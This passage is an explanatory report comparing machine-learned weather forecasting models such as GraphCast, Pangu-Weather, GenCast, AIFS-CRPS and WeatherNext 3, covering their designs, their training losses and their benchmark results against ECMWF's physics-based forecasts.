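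Keisler, like GraphCast's developers, instead used a single network that forecasts six hours ahead, and trained it on sequences of up to twelve steps, each starting from the previous step's output. Pathak and colleagues trained FourCastNet on sequences of only two steps.

### AIFS, a combination

ECMWF's first AIFS followed the graph designs of Keisler and GraphCast. The version described in *AIFS*, from May 2024, has a graph encoder and decoder, but its processor is a transformer with a sliding window. The window restricts attention to nearby points, much as Pangu-Weather's windows do.

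AIFS also uses a grid that suits the globe better. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, describes it as a reduced Gaussian grid, which has fewer points in the rows near the poles. ECMWF trained the model on ERA5 for 1979 to 2018, then continued training it on its own operational analyses to prepare it for the kind of data that live forecasts start from. AIFS predicts rain and cloud cover as well as the usual quantities on 13 levels.

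The table sets the five designs side by side.

| Model | Pressure levels | Points in the processor | How distant places exchange information | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 13 | 5,882 nodes | Nine rounds of messages between neighbours | 6 hours |
| FourCastNet | 4 | 16,200 patches | Waves across the whole map | 6 hours |
| Pangu-Weather | 13 | 521,280 blocks, then 131,040 | Attention in shifting windows | 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours |
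| GraphCast | 37 | 40,962 nodes | 16 rounds of messages along short and long edges | 6 hours |
| AIFS (2024) | 13 | — | Attention in a sliding window | 6 hours |

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Training needs a loss function, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Keisler, GraphCast's developers and ECMWF all used the mean squared error, with weights that vary by quantity and height. (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) calls the version of AIFS with this loss AIFS Single.) Squared error is convenient and matches the RMSE that forecasters use to judge the result, but it rewards vague forecasts.

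Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the wind will be 20 metres per second in the town it hits and zero in the other. A forecast of 10 for both towns is wrong by 10 in each, so its mean squared error is 100 whichever town is hit. A forecast of 20 for one town and zero for the other is exactly right half the time, but otherwise it is wrong by 20 in both towns, for a mean squared error of 400. Its average is 200, twice that of the first forecast, even though neither town will have a wind of 10.

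This follows from a general rule. If the true value $y$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-y)^2\bigr] = (f-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best choice is always the mean, which here is 10. If the storm could hit any of ten towns, the mean would be 2 metres per second in each. More outcomes are possible further ahead, so a network that minimises squared error blurs the later days of its forecast the most, as GraphCast did after training on longer chains of steps. Averaging a physics-based ensemble also blurs the forecast. Rasp and colleagues point out that the average of ECMWF's 50 forecasts often scores very well as a single forecast, even though it is not a realistic state of the atmosphere.

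Pangu-Weather is an exception, because Huawei trained it on the mean absolute error, which does not square the misses and so favours the median over the mean. For the two towns, a forecast of 10 for both and a forecast that picks one town have the same average error, 10, so the loss no longer favours the vague forecast. But if five towns are equally at risk, each has an 80% chance of calm, so the median for each is zero and the forecast with the lowest expected error has no storm anywhere. Bi and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's maps were smoother than those of the IFS, and that the model underestimated extremes more at longer forecast ranges.

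The physics-based IFS does not blur in this way, since it calculates one possible future from its equations. Lam and colleagues tested how much blurring had helped GraphCast by blurring both forecasts, each by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of targets, compared with 90.3% before this step. So blurring accounts for few of GraphCast's wins, although these percentages do not show how much the margins shrank.

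### What the papers reported

In February 2022 Keisler compared the new model with the American and ECMWF physics-based forecasts for 2020, leaving out the tropics. Keisler shifted the new model's scores by six hours to offset the advantage it gained from ERA5's later observations. The new model was generally better than the American one and a little worse than ECMWF's, which the abstract calls "comparable".

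FourCastNet was about as accurate as the IFS for roughly three days, and sometimes more accurate over the first two, for instance on rain and surface wind. Pathak and colleagues acknowledged that the IFS was more accurate in general. They used IFS forecasts from a public archive with an 18 km grid, not the 9 km HRES.

Huawei used the same archive for its main tests and used HRES only for tracking cyclones. On weather from 2018, Pangu-Weather's errors were typically 10% lower than those of the IFS and 30% lower than FourCastNet's. For surface temperature five days ahead, the RMSE was 1.53 degrees for Pangu-Weather, 1.75 for the IFS and 2.00 for FourCastNet. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were typically as accurate as IFS forecasts that looked 10 to 15 hours less far ahead. Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 data in these tests, and Bi and colleagues cautioned that live forecasts might turn out differently.

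The GraphCast paper has the most thorough comparison with HRES. It covers 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of variable and level at 20 forecast ranges, 12 hours apart. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%. (The first version of the paper used 40 ranges, six hours apart, and reported a lower error on 90.0% of 2,760 targets.) To limit GraphCast's advantage from the later observations in ERA5, the comparison used only GraphCast forecasts starting at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when ERA5 includes observations from no further ahead than the HRES analysis does.

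HRES beat GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in GraphCast's training loss. GraphCast's share of significant wins rises from 90% to 96.9% without the highest of the 13 levels in the comparison, and to 99.7% without the highest two. A report can accurately cite either 90% or 99.7% if it states which levels it includes.

ECMWF tested AIFS against both analyses and direct measurements, and reported highly skilled forecasts of the upper air, surface weather and cyclone tracks. Direct measurements are a useful check because a model trained on analyses could learn their errors and still score well when tested against analyses.

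### What the different designs imply

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are the best evidence that success did not depend on one particular design. Both teams trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, and within eight weeks of each other both reported beating ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on most or all of what they tested. But Pangu-Weather uses attention between three-dimensional blocks and has four networks with different time steps, trained to minimise absolute error. GraphCast passes messages on a mesh and has a single network, trained on long chains of forecast steps to minimise squared error. Pangu-Weather's networks have about 256 million parameters in total, seven times as many as GraphCast's. GraphCast uses almost none of Pangu-Weather's design, so Google DeepMind could still have built it if Huawei had kept that design secret.

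The main components were also already public. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a paper on a later model, notes that developers of learned weather models have typically taken networks from computer vision and added features to suit the atmosphere, and that most have used the same basic training procedure. Huawei adapted a published image network, and Nvidia a published method for mixing image patches. Huawei and Google DeepMind beat physics-based forecasts largely by adapting existing networks, less than two years after a 2021 survey had predicted that learned models would need "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" to do so.

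FourCastNet is the main difficulty for this argument. It used the same archive and the same grid as Pangu-Weather, yet its error in 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead was 63% larger, so some designs were evidently much worse than others. The processor may not be the cause, though, because FourCastNet also had far fewer pressure levels and much less training on its own output. Pathak and colleagues found that its skill improved as they added variables. Pangu-Weather's six-hour network also lost accuracy quickly when Bi and colleagues ran it 28 times in a row, as FourCastNet does for a week's forecast. A later design with spherical waves succeeded, which suggests that the basic approach was sound. Nobody has published a test of FourCastNet's processor with Pangu-Weather's inputs and training, so it's hard to say how much of the gap came from the use of waves.

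The three graph models (Keisler's, GraphCast and AIFS) are related, so they count as fewer than three independent successes. Keisler drew heavily on a 2021 paper about simulating physical systems with graph networks, and three of that paper's four authors later co-wrote GraphCast. *Beyond Grid Data* (2024), a survey of graph networks in Earth observation, describes GraphCast as building on Keisler's model. Lam and colleagues thank Keisler for advice, and AIFS grew out of both models. Without the 2021 paper, all three models might have come later or looked quite different. FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather also share some ancestry, since both descend from the vision transformer. The five models therefore come from perhaps two or three separate lines of work, two of which had beaten physics-based forecasts by the end of 2022.

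It's also possible that the scarce ingredient was something the successful models had in common. Keisler's model, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast all have at least 13 pressure levels and some way to limit the build-up of errors over many steps. FourCastNet has fewer levels and does less to limit errors. These choices may have mattered more than the type of processor, but they weren't secret either. Huawei took its 13 levels from the public WeatherBench test, and Keisler had described training on chains of twelve steps ten months before GraphCast appeared.

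The published models are a biased sample, because teams seldom write papers about networks that failed. Several groups may have tried other designs and given up on them. If so, good designs are rarer than the papers suggest, although more than one team had found one by the end of 2022.

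## How the ensemble models work: GenCast and its rivals

Single forecasts like those of GraphCast and the first AIFS hide risk because they come close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, bringing a wind of 20 metres per second to one and none to the other, the average is 10 in both. A town that closes its harbour at 15 would leave it open, despite a 50% chance of a wind of 20. Fifty separate forecasts, half with the storm in A and half with it in B, would show that chance.

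Many users also need to know how the weather in different places varies together. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2024), the journal paper on GenCast, gives the example of wind farms, whose total output varies more when the wind at all of them rises and falls together. So each member (separate forecast) of an ensemble has to be a realistic state of the whole atmosphere.

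The easy way to get an ensemble from a single-forecast model is to run it many times from slightly different starting states. Price and colleagues tried this with a version of their own network. It matched or beat ENS on 82% of targets, but its members were blurred and too similar to each other, so the ensemble was overconfident. When they scored the highest value within each region, it matched or beat ENS on 50% of targets.

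A better ensemble needs a network that learns the range of possible outcomes. In mathematical terms, the model has to draw samples from

$$P\bigl(X^{t+1} \mid X^{t}, X^{t-1}\bigr),$$

the probability distribution of the next state of the atmosphere given the last two, where GraphCast estimates only its mean. The model draws one next state, feeds it back in and draws again until it reaches day 15. Developers have mainly used two methods to train such a network.

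### Diffusion

GenCast uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In training, random noise is added to a real 12-hour change in the weather from ERA5, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide it. The network learns to recover the original change from the noisy version and the two preceding states of the atmosphere. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and refines it in 20 steps into a predicted change, which it adds to the present state to get the weather 12 hours later. Starting with different noise produces a different member of the ensemble.

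The network still minimises squared error, the loss that blurred GraphCast's forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network's ideal output is an average, but only over futures that fit both the noisy map and the past weather. The number of futures that fit shrinks as the noise falls.

The two towns show how this works. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the winds on the noisy map and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The odds that the storm belongs in A are then

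$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{20\,(y_A - y_B)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the noisy map has 5 metres per second more wind in A than in B. When $\sigma$ is 20, this difference makes a storm in A only 56% likely, so the best guess is a wind of 11.2 metres per second in A and 8.8 in B. When $\sigma$ has fallen to 5, the same difference makes a storm in A 98% likely, and the best guess is 19.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The early steps therefore produce a vague map, and the later ones turn a small random difference into a definite storm. Different noise could have put the storm in B.

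This repetition is slow. Each of the 20 steps takes two passes through the network, except the last, which takes one, so GenCast needs 39 passes to forecast 12 hours and 1,170 to forecast 15 days. A model that makes each six-hour step in one pass needs 60 for the same 15 days. GenCast still finishes a 15-day forecast in about 8 minutes on one of Google's own processors, and an ensemble's forecasts can run in parallel on many of them.

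Google DeepMind adapted GraphCast's network for GenCast. GenCast keeps the encoder and decoder, and its processor is a transformer in which each mesh point attends to others within 32 links, or roughly 3,500 km.

### GenCast against ENS

Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They compared the CRPS of 50-member GenCast and ENS ensembles on 1,320 combinations of variable, level and forecast range. GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of them, and on 99.6% of those more than 36 hours ahead. (The first figure is 97.4% in the preprint, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023).) The gains were often largest in the first three to five days, at 10% to 30% for surface weather and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere.

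GenCast's advantage was smaller for the ensemble averages, where it had a significantly lower RMSE on 78% of targets. In a simplified test using the locations of 5,344 real wind farms, GenCast's forecasts of regional wind power were about 20% better than ENS's up to two days ahead. Price and colleagues left rain out of the main results because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data.

The test favoured GenCast in some ways. It compared GenCast with an older version of ENS, whose 0.2-degree grid ECMWF refined to 0.1 degrees in mid-2023. GenCast also started from ERA5, although Price and colleagues chose starting times that limited its advantage from later observations. The test scored each model against its own analysis, which does not reward ENS for representing uncertainty in the starting state. GenCast does not represent that uncertainty, because every member starts from the same two analyses.

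A later paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), answers part of this. It compared the live version of GenCast with ENS for all of 2023, scoring both against ECMWF's operational analyses, and found that the earlier results held. The team also works at Google DeepMind, but this test is closer to real use.

### Training on the CRPS

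The second method makes each member in a single pass. The network receives random numbers along with the weather, and different numbers give different forecasts. In training, the program makes a small ensemble this way and adjusts the network to lower its CRPS. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, which describes ECMWF's version, give the formula, which for $M$ members $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and an observed value $o$ amounts to

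$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|a_i-o| \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,k}|a_i-a_k|\right)$$

The first term is the mean distance of the members from the observation. The second is half the mean distance between members, including each member's zero distance from itself.

Suppose two members forecast 10 and 14 degrees and the thermometer shows 15. Their errors are 5 and 1, which average 3. The distances between members, including each member paired with itself, are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, and half of that is 1. The score is therefore 3 − 1 = 2. A single forecast of 12, the mean of the two members, scores 3 because it has no spread to subtract.

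The second term rewards spread, and the first limits it, because members too far from the observation raise the score. In the storm example, a single forecast of 10 metres per second scores 10 in each town. Two members, one placing the storm in A and the other in B, score 5 in each town wherever the storm goes. The network therefore gets a lower, better score when each member predicts a definite outcome and those outcomes differ between members.

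Training ensembles often have only two members, and the standard formula gives a small ensemble a worse score than a large one from the same distribution. The "fair" CRPS corrects for this by replacing $M^2$ with $M(M-1)$, which lowers the score in the temperature example from 2 to 1. But if every member except one is exactly right, the last can take any value without changing the fair score. Lang and colleagues fixed this by combining 95% of the fair score with 5% of the standard one, which gives 1.05 in the example.

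A more serious weakness is that this loss scores each place separately. Suppose one member has the storm in both towns and the other has it in neither. This ensemble also scores 5 in each town and gives each the correct 50% chance of a storm, but neither member predicts weather that could happen. Developers therefore need another way to make the members realistic, and ECMWF, Google DeepMind and Nvidia each found a different one.

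### AIFS-CRPS

ECMWF's model feeds in separate random numbers at every point of the processor, and a small network learns to turn them into useful variations. The rest of the design largely follows the earlier AIFS. In live forecasts, the members also start from the slightly different initial conditions that ECMWF prepares for ENS.

In early tests, small-scale noise built up during long forecasts. Lang and colleagues traced it to the usual practice of predicting a change and adding it to the present state. To move a storm, the network has to cancel it exactly in its old position, and any slight error leaves a trace that affects the next step. ECMWF solved this by smoothing the present state $x_t$ before adding the change:

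$$x_{t+1} = U\bigl(D(x_t)\bigr) + f(x_t)$$

Here $D$ reduces the state to a coarse grid of about 2.5 degrees, $U$ returns it to the original grid, and $f$ is the network, which now has to generate the fine detail at each step.

Lang and colleagues compared AIFS-CRPS with the upgraded 9 km ENS from February to September 2024, using 50 members for each. AIFS-CRPS was better on most variables, by 5% to 20% for much of the upper air. It was often worse at very high altitudes, which had little weight in its training. Its rain forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards the end of the forecast.

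### Functional Generative Networks

Alet and colleagues call their design, which is the basis of Google's WeatherNext 2, a Functional Generative Network. At each six-hour step, a member receives 32 random numbers, which adjust the network in the same way everywhere on the globe. The output has about 87 million values, but for a given input they can vary in only 32 independent ways, so the weather in neighbouring places has to vary together. Alet and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that this is why the members look realistic. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, they trained four copies of the network separately and took a quarter of the members from each.

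In forecasts for 2023, with 56 ensemble members per model, the new model had a better CRPS than the live version of GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%. It also produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster, although each copy of the model has about three times as many parameters as GenCast and takes twice as many time steps.

Much of the gain seems to come from the training method, because the network is very similar to GenCast's. A stripped-down version with a single copy of the network, the same depth and width as GenCast, and no training on multi-step forecasts beat GenCast on almost everything. However, some forecast fields, especially humidity at high altitude, show faint, unrealistic honeycomb patterns from the mesh.

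### Nvidia's two approaches

FourCastNet 3 keeps the original FourCastNet's use of waves but fits them to a sphere. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) combined these global waves with filters that act on small areas, and found that four local layers for every global one worked best. To keep the ensemble members realistic, they added a second term to the loss, which applies the CRPS to the waves that make up each map. This term penalises an ensemble with too much or too little fine detail, even if its values at each point score well.

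In a test on 2020 weather, FourCastNet 3 beat ENS by nearly the same margin as GenCast did. It makes a 15-day forecast in one minute on a single Nvidia processor, and its maps stay realistic for up to 60 days.

Six months later, another Nvidia team took almost the opposite approach. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) argue that weather models don't need networks designed specially for the globe. Their model, Atlas, shrinks the weather map to a one-degree grid by simple interpolation and predicts how it will change in the next step with a standard transformer from image generation. A second transformer restores the 0.25-degree detail, using the full-resolution map from the previous step.

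They trained three versions of the forecasting part, one with diffusion, one with the CRPS, and one with stochastic interpolants, a relative of diffusion that starts from the present weather instead of pure noise. All three beat ENS on most variables. The interpolant version also beat GenCast for about the first seven days. After that, the difference was too small to detect with only 28 starting dates.

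### Which method works better

ECMWF tried both diffusion and training on the CRPS. Its first learned ensemble used diffusion and scored competitively with ENS, but ECMWF reports that training on the CRPS gave more accurate forecasts and required less computation. Its account gives no figures for the comparison.

Other teams' results support the claim that diffusion models take longer to run. On the same processor, Atlas takes 88 seconds for a six-hour step with diffusion and 3.3 seconds with CRPS training. The table gives times for a 15-day forecast, though they come from different hardware.

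| Model | Training method | Time step | Time for one 15-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Diffusion | 12 hours | 8 minutes (Google TPU v5) |
| AIFS-CRPS, 0.25 degrees | CRPS | 6 hours | 4 minutes (Nvidia A100) |
| Functional Generative Network | CRPS | 6 hours | Just under 1 minute (Google TPU v5p) |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS, also applied to waves | 6 hours | 1 minute (Nvidia H100) |
| Atlas, diffusion version | Diffusion | 6 hours | About 88 minutes (Nvidia A100) |
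| Atlas, CRPS version | CRPS, also applied to waves | 6 hours | About 3 minutes (Nvidia A100) |

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Google DeepMind's results agree with ECMWF's, but the interpolant version of Atlas was its most accurate in the first week. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days eight to ten. So ECMWF's finding may be true of its own network but not of all networks.

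CRPS training may also suit short steps better than long ones. Park and colleagues trained several networks to jump three or five days ahead, and found that these began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new data. They then gave the networks partly noisy versions of the future during training, as in diffusion, but still made each forecast in one pass. With Google's design, this lowered the error by about 9% for a three-day jump but by less than 1% for a 12-hour one. Current models take steps of 6 or 12 hours, so they have little to gain from this method. Park and colleagues show that ordinary CRPS training is a special case of it, in which the future is always pure noise.

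### WeatherNext 3

WeatherNext 3 uses a larger version of the Functional Generative Network, with different inputs and outputs. Its satellite input lets it make a new forecast every hour, while most global models make one every six hours. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the newest satellite image is from 13:00, but the newest available analysis is from 06:00. WeatherNext 3 takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and combines it with the images up to 13:00. Rasp and colleagues found that hourly updates added two to three hours of forecast range for rain. The model still relies on ECMWF's physics, even for the hours between analyses.

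It also predicts surface weather every hour on a 0.1-degree grid (about 11 km), the same as ENS. Most earlier learned models went no finer than the 0.25-degree grid of the public ERA5 data. For the finer grid, Google used ECMWF's operational data from 2016 onwards.

The third change is to train on measurements as well as analyses. One part of the network learns from about 5,000 airport weather stations, roughly 15,000 stations in regional networks, and from ships and buoys. It can then predict temperature and humidity for any location, given details such as its elevation. At airport stations that Google kept out of training, its temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and 40% lower than ENS's at short range. Early versions had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, so Google filled the gaps with values from the analyses.

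WeatherNext 3 learns to predict rain from two satellite-based estimates. Rasp and colleagues found that its error was up to 60% lower than those of the earlier models when measured against one of these estimates, 30% lower against American ground radar, and 10% lower against rain gauges. The 60% figure is the least convincing, because the model was trained on the same estimate used to test it.

Away from the surface, WeatherNext 3 shows a smaller gain over WeatherNext 2, roughly 5% or about six hours of forecast range. It also trains on cyclone records, and it scored better than ECMWF's AIFS ENS v2 over six weeks in the summer of 2026. Individual members still show hexagonal patterns, particularly in rain, and the station forecasts can jump between six-hour steps.

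### A looser cluster

How long rivals took to catch up with GenCast depends on whether the standard is ENS or GenCast itself. ECMWF's diffusion ensemble was competitive with ENS about six months after GenCast appeared, and AIFS-CRPS clearly beat ENS after a year, in December 2024. That same month, researchers in France, Germany and the United States posted *ArchesWeatherGen*, which describes a model that uses a variant of diffusion and beat ENS on all the main variables in the WeatherBench test.

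FourCastNet 3 nearly matched GenCast in a direct comparison 19 months after GenCast appeared, and at 25 months Atlas outperformed GenCast for the first week of the forecast. Google had published the design behind WeatherNext 2 a month before FourCastNet 3 appeared. Google's lead over Nvidia in ensemble forecasts was therefore longer than Huawei's lead over Google in single forecasts, which was less than eight weeks.

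Google's lead over ECMWF is harder to judge. GenCast's best gains over ENS look larger than those of AIFS-CRPS, but GenCast was tested against an older version of ENS, in a different year and from different starting data. Lang and colleagues did not compare AIFS-CRPS with GenCast, so ECMWF may have caught up by the end of 2024.

GenCast's rivals caught up partly through methods of their own. ECMWF began with the same general method as GenCast, then switched to one that suited it better. Nvidia came close to GenCast twice, first with CRPS training and a very different network, then with a standard transformer. The CRPS dates from 1976, and weather services already used it to score ensembles, so any team could have thought of training on it. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics and machine learning, included it in training in 2023, before AIFS-CRPS.

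ECMWF and Google DeepMind influenced each other, so ECMWF's claim that Google DeepMind adopted its approach for WeatherNext 2 needs qualifying. Alet and colleagues cite AIFS-CRPS, but as one of four related models, and their network takes in random numbers through a mechanism that GenCast already had.

GenCast probably helped rival teams even when they used other methods. They knew from December 2023 that a learned ensemble could beat ENS, and once Google released a trained version, Nvidia could run it and compare Atlas with it directly.

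## How close the models are when scored on the same data

Most of the scores so far come from the developers, who chose their own test years, starting data and models to compare against. Huawei tested Pangu-Weather on 2018, Google DeepMind tested GenCast on 2019, and Nvidia tested FourCastNet 3 on 2020. Some years are harder to forecast than others, so a difference of a few percent between two of these scores may come from the test year rather than the models. To compare the models' skill, someone has to run them for the same dates and score them in the same way.

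### WeatherBench 2

The best-known shared benchmark is WeatherBench 2, which Rasp and colleagues at Google built with researchers from Google DeepMind and ECMWF. It scores every forecast that starts at midnight or noon UTC in 2020. It first averages all forecasts onto a 1.5-degree grid, so that models with coarse grids are not penalized for missing fine detail. It compares the learned models' forecasts with ERA5, and the IFS forecasts with ECMWF's operational analysis. The two analyses differ slightly, so scoring the IFS against ERA5 would give it an error even at the start of the forecast.

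In the benchmark's first results, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and the Chinese model FuXi all did well against HRES, with scores similar to those in their developers' papers. Their RMSE was lower than that of the average of ECMWF's ensemble for the first three to six days, and higher after that. The relative differences between models were much the same for 2018. The benchmark's website, which Rasp and colleagues keep up to date, also includes versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that start from ECMWF's operational analysis, as a live forecast would, and these score very similarly to the versions that start from ERA5.

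The order changes for rain. HRES came first on a score that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy, and the blurrier forecasts did worse. The order reversed on RMSE.

WeatherBench 2 compares complete forecasting systems, and developers may choose their own inputs and training years. The GraphCast version in the test had trained on data up to 2019, two more years of data than Pangu-Weather, and recent data is known to help GraphCast. A gap between their scores therefore doesn't show which network is better.

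Siegert (2026), in *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, ran five models from the same ERA5 initial conditions on 52 dates in 2024 to test whether they still work with less precise arithmetic. The runs at normal precision can also be used to rank the models. One day ahead, Microsoft's Aurora had the lowest error for every variable, and Pangu-Weather came second. Ten days ahead, Pangu-Weather was level with Aurora or marginally better. FourCastNet and its successor, which uses spherical harmonics, had the highest errors at both five and ten days.

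The tie at ten days is surprising because Pangu-Weather dates from 2022, while this version of Aurora came out in 2026 and has more than four times as many parameters. FastNet, a British model with a coarse grid of about one degree, was among the worst at one day but second or third by day ten. A clear skill gap at one day can therefore shrink to almost nothing by day ten. That could mean the models are equally good at long ranges, or that something else limits them all.

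### ECMWF runs Pangu-Weather

Google leads WeatherBench 2 and is also one of the competitors. ECMWF's early tests are useful because its interests were different. It had thought learned models were unlikely to become operational, and they now threatened to outdo its own. In June 2023, *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues) reported that the main scores of the publicly released models held up when ECMWF ran them itself.

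Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) report the full results in *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They ran Pangu-Weather forecasts for March 2022 to February 2023, starting from the same operational analysis as the IFS. These were past dates, but the model had only the information available to a live forecast. They also ran it from ERA5, and ran the IFS on a coarser grid similar to Pangu-Weather's.

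In the extra runs, Pangu-Weather generally did better from the operational analysis than from ERA5 for about the first four days. This is evidence against one of the main suspicions about learned models, that their success depends on ERA5's later observations. The operational analysis uses a newer version of the IFS and a 9 km grid, which seem to have helped more than the later observations did.

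The other suspicion was that Pangu-Weather smoothed its forecasts. To check, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues measured each forecast's "activity", the standard deviation of its departures from the normal weather for the time of year. Smoothing a forecast towards the average lowers its activity. Pangu-Weather's activity was similar to that of the IFS and did not fall significantly over ten days, whereas the ensemble average's did. But large weather systems dominate this measure, so the test rules out heavy smoothing only for those systems. Pangu-Weather's maps visibly lacked small-scale detail.

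With both effects controlled for, Pangu-Weather was about as accurate as the IFS beyond three days for 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature (about 1.5 km up) in the northern winter. Results were similar for surface temperature when the forecasts were compared with measurements from European weather stations. Unlike the IFS, Pangu-Weather had an average error in one direction that kept growing throughout the forecast.

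Huawei had claimed more than a tie. In its own tests, Pangu-Weather's errors were about 10% lower than those of the IFS, but those tests covered a different year and the whole globe, and used an older version of the IFS. The tie also falls short of the improvement ECMWF has reported from its live forecasts. Still, it confirmed that an outside team had roughly matched the world's best physics-based forecast within a few months of setting out to publish such a model.

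### WP-MIP

The widest comparison comes from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations weather agency. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of forecasts from 11 institutions, covering ten physics-based models, six learned models and three hybrids, in which a learned model steers the large-scale weather of a physics-based one. Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, starting three days apart so that successive forecasts are largely independent. The organisers chose 2024 because many learned models were trained on data up to 2022.

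Each institution can contribute two sets of forecasts, one started from ECMWF's operational analysis and the other from the institution's own analysis. Comparing the sets shows how much of a model's score depends on its starting state. The organisers score forecasts against analyses from five centres, because a model tends to score better when it is compared only with its own centre's analysis.

The early results are for temperature at 500 hPa. The table describes the six learned models and shows how well they forecast from their own institutions' analyses.

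| Weather service | Design | Main training data | Further training on analyses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Based on GraphCast | ERA5 | ECMWF's | Similar to the IFS |
| Japan | Based on GraphCast | ERA5 | ECMWF's | Similar to the IFS |
| United States | Based on GraphCast | ERA5 | ECMWF's and its own | Similar to the IFS |
| ECMWF | AIFS | ERA5 | ECMWF's | Lower error than the GraphCast-based models |
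| China | Encoder and decoder that work at several scales | ERA5 | None | Lowest error after day seven, with heavy smoothing |
| Germany | Graph network with attention, 13 km grid | ICON-DREAM, a German dataset | None | Error grows faster than in the others |

Three national weather services used GraphCast's design and matched the IFS, even though they started from different analyses. Their results show how widely a published design can spread, but they are not three independent discoveries.

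The Chinese model shows how misleading RMSE can be. Its developers trained it on forecasts as long as ten days, and it learned to remove whatever it could not predict. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues measured the wind's energy at each scale in the day-ten forecasts. All six learned models had too little energy at scales below about 2,000 km, but the Chinese model had too little even at about 8,000 km, the size of a continent. Its forecasts looked like the average of an ensemble. The German model, which trained only on three-hour forecasts, kept the most detail, which raised its RMSE.

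The Canadian and British hybrids were about as accurate as the IFS. Their errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the learned models that guided them, apparently because the hybrids restored realistic small-scale weather.

WP-MIP includes no models from companies, so it can't show whether Google or Nvidia is ahead of the weather services.

### Google against ECMWF in summer 2026

Rasp and colleagues at Google scored the live forecasts of Google's and ECMWF's newest models, WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2, from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS for every upper-level variable, by an average of roughly 10% over the first week of the forecast.

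Six weeks is a short test, and all of it falls in one season. Two forecasts a day give 84 starting times, but forecasts made 12 hours apart describe much the same weather, so there are far fewer independent cases. Google chose these dates because WeatherNext 3 had trained on data up to 30 June so that it could learn from ECMWF's newly upgraded analyses. AIFS ENS v2 had also trained on some of the upgraded data. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading much into the smaller differences.

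Google also scored the two models against different ground truths. For WeatherNext 3, it used ECMWF's analysis, converted directly to a 0.25-degree grid. For AIFS ENS, it used that system's own starting state, which comes from the same analysis but passes through a coarser grid first. Each model was therefore scored against the version closest to its own starting data. This seems fair, but the conversion affects the scores meaningfully, so some of the 10% could come from this difference. Ensemble size matters much less. WeatherNext 3 has 64 members and AIFS ENS has 51, which would lower WeatherNext 3's CRPS by only about 0.4% if both ensembles were reliable.

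Weather stations give a cleaner test, because both models are scored against the same measurements. At airport stations that Google had kept out of training, WeatherNext 3 had substantially lower errors in temperature and humidity, and its wind forecasts were about 5% better. AIFS ENS was roughly level with WeatherNext 2 on temperature and slightly worse on wind. Its rain forecasts compared well with those of WeatherNext 2 and ENS, but were much worse than WeatherNext 3's when scored against rain gauges.

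Google probably did have a lead over ECMWF in the summer of 2026. Brightband's live scores, which Google cites, also suggest this. The size of the lead is much less certain, because the 10% figure comes from one short test by Google itself.

In January 2026, Kossaifi and colleagues compared Nvidia's Atlas with Google's GenCast. By then GenCast was two years old, and Google's WeatherNext 2 had overtaken it. Nvidia chose GenCast because it was the strongest public ensemble model with similar training data, and Google had not yet released WeatherNext 2's weights. Both models started from ERA5 on the same dates, with 56 members each, and Atlas scored better over the first week. This shows that Nvidia had passed Google's 2023 model, but not how far it was behind Google's best model in 2026. Adding up percentages from separate tests would not give that gap, because the tests used different years,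 starting data and variables.

### Turning 10% into time

Forecasters often convert a lower error into forecast range, by asking how much further ahead the better model can forecast with the same error. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's improvement of roughly 5% over WeatherNext 2 adds about six hours. At that rate, the 10% gap between WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS is about 12 hours, so WeatherNext 3's forecast for five days ahead would be about as accurate as AIFS ENS's for four and a half.

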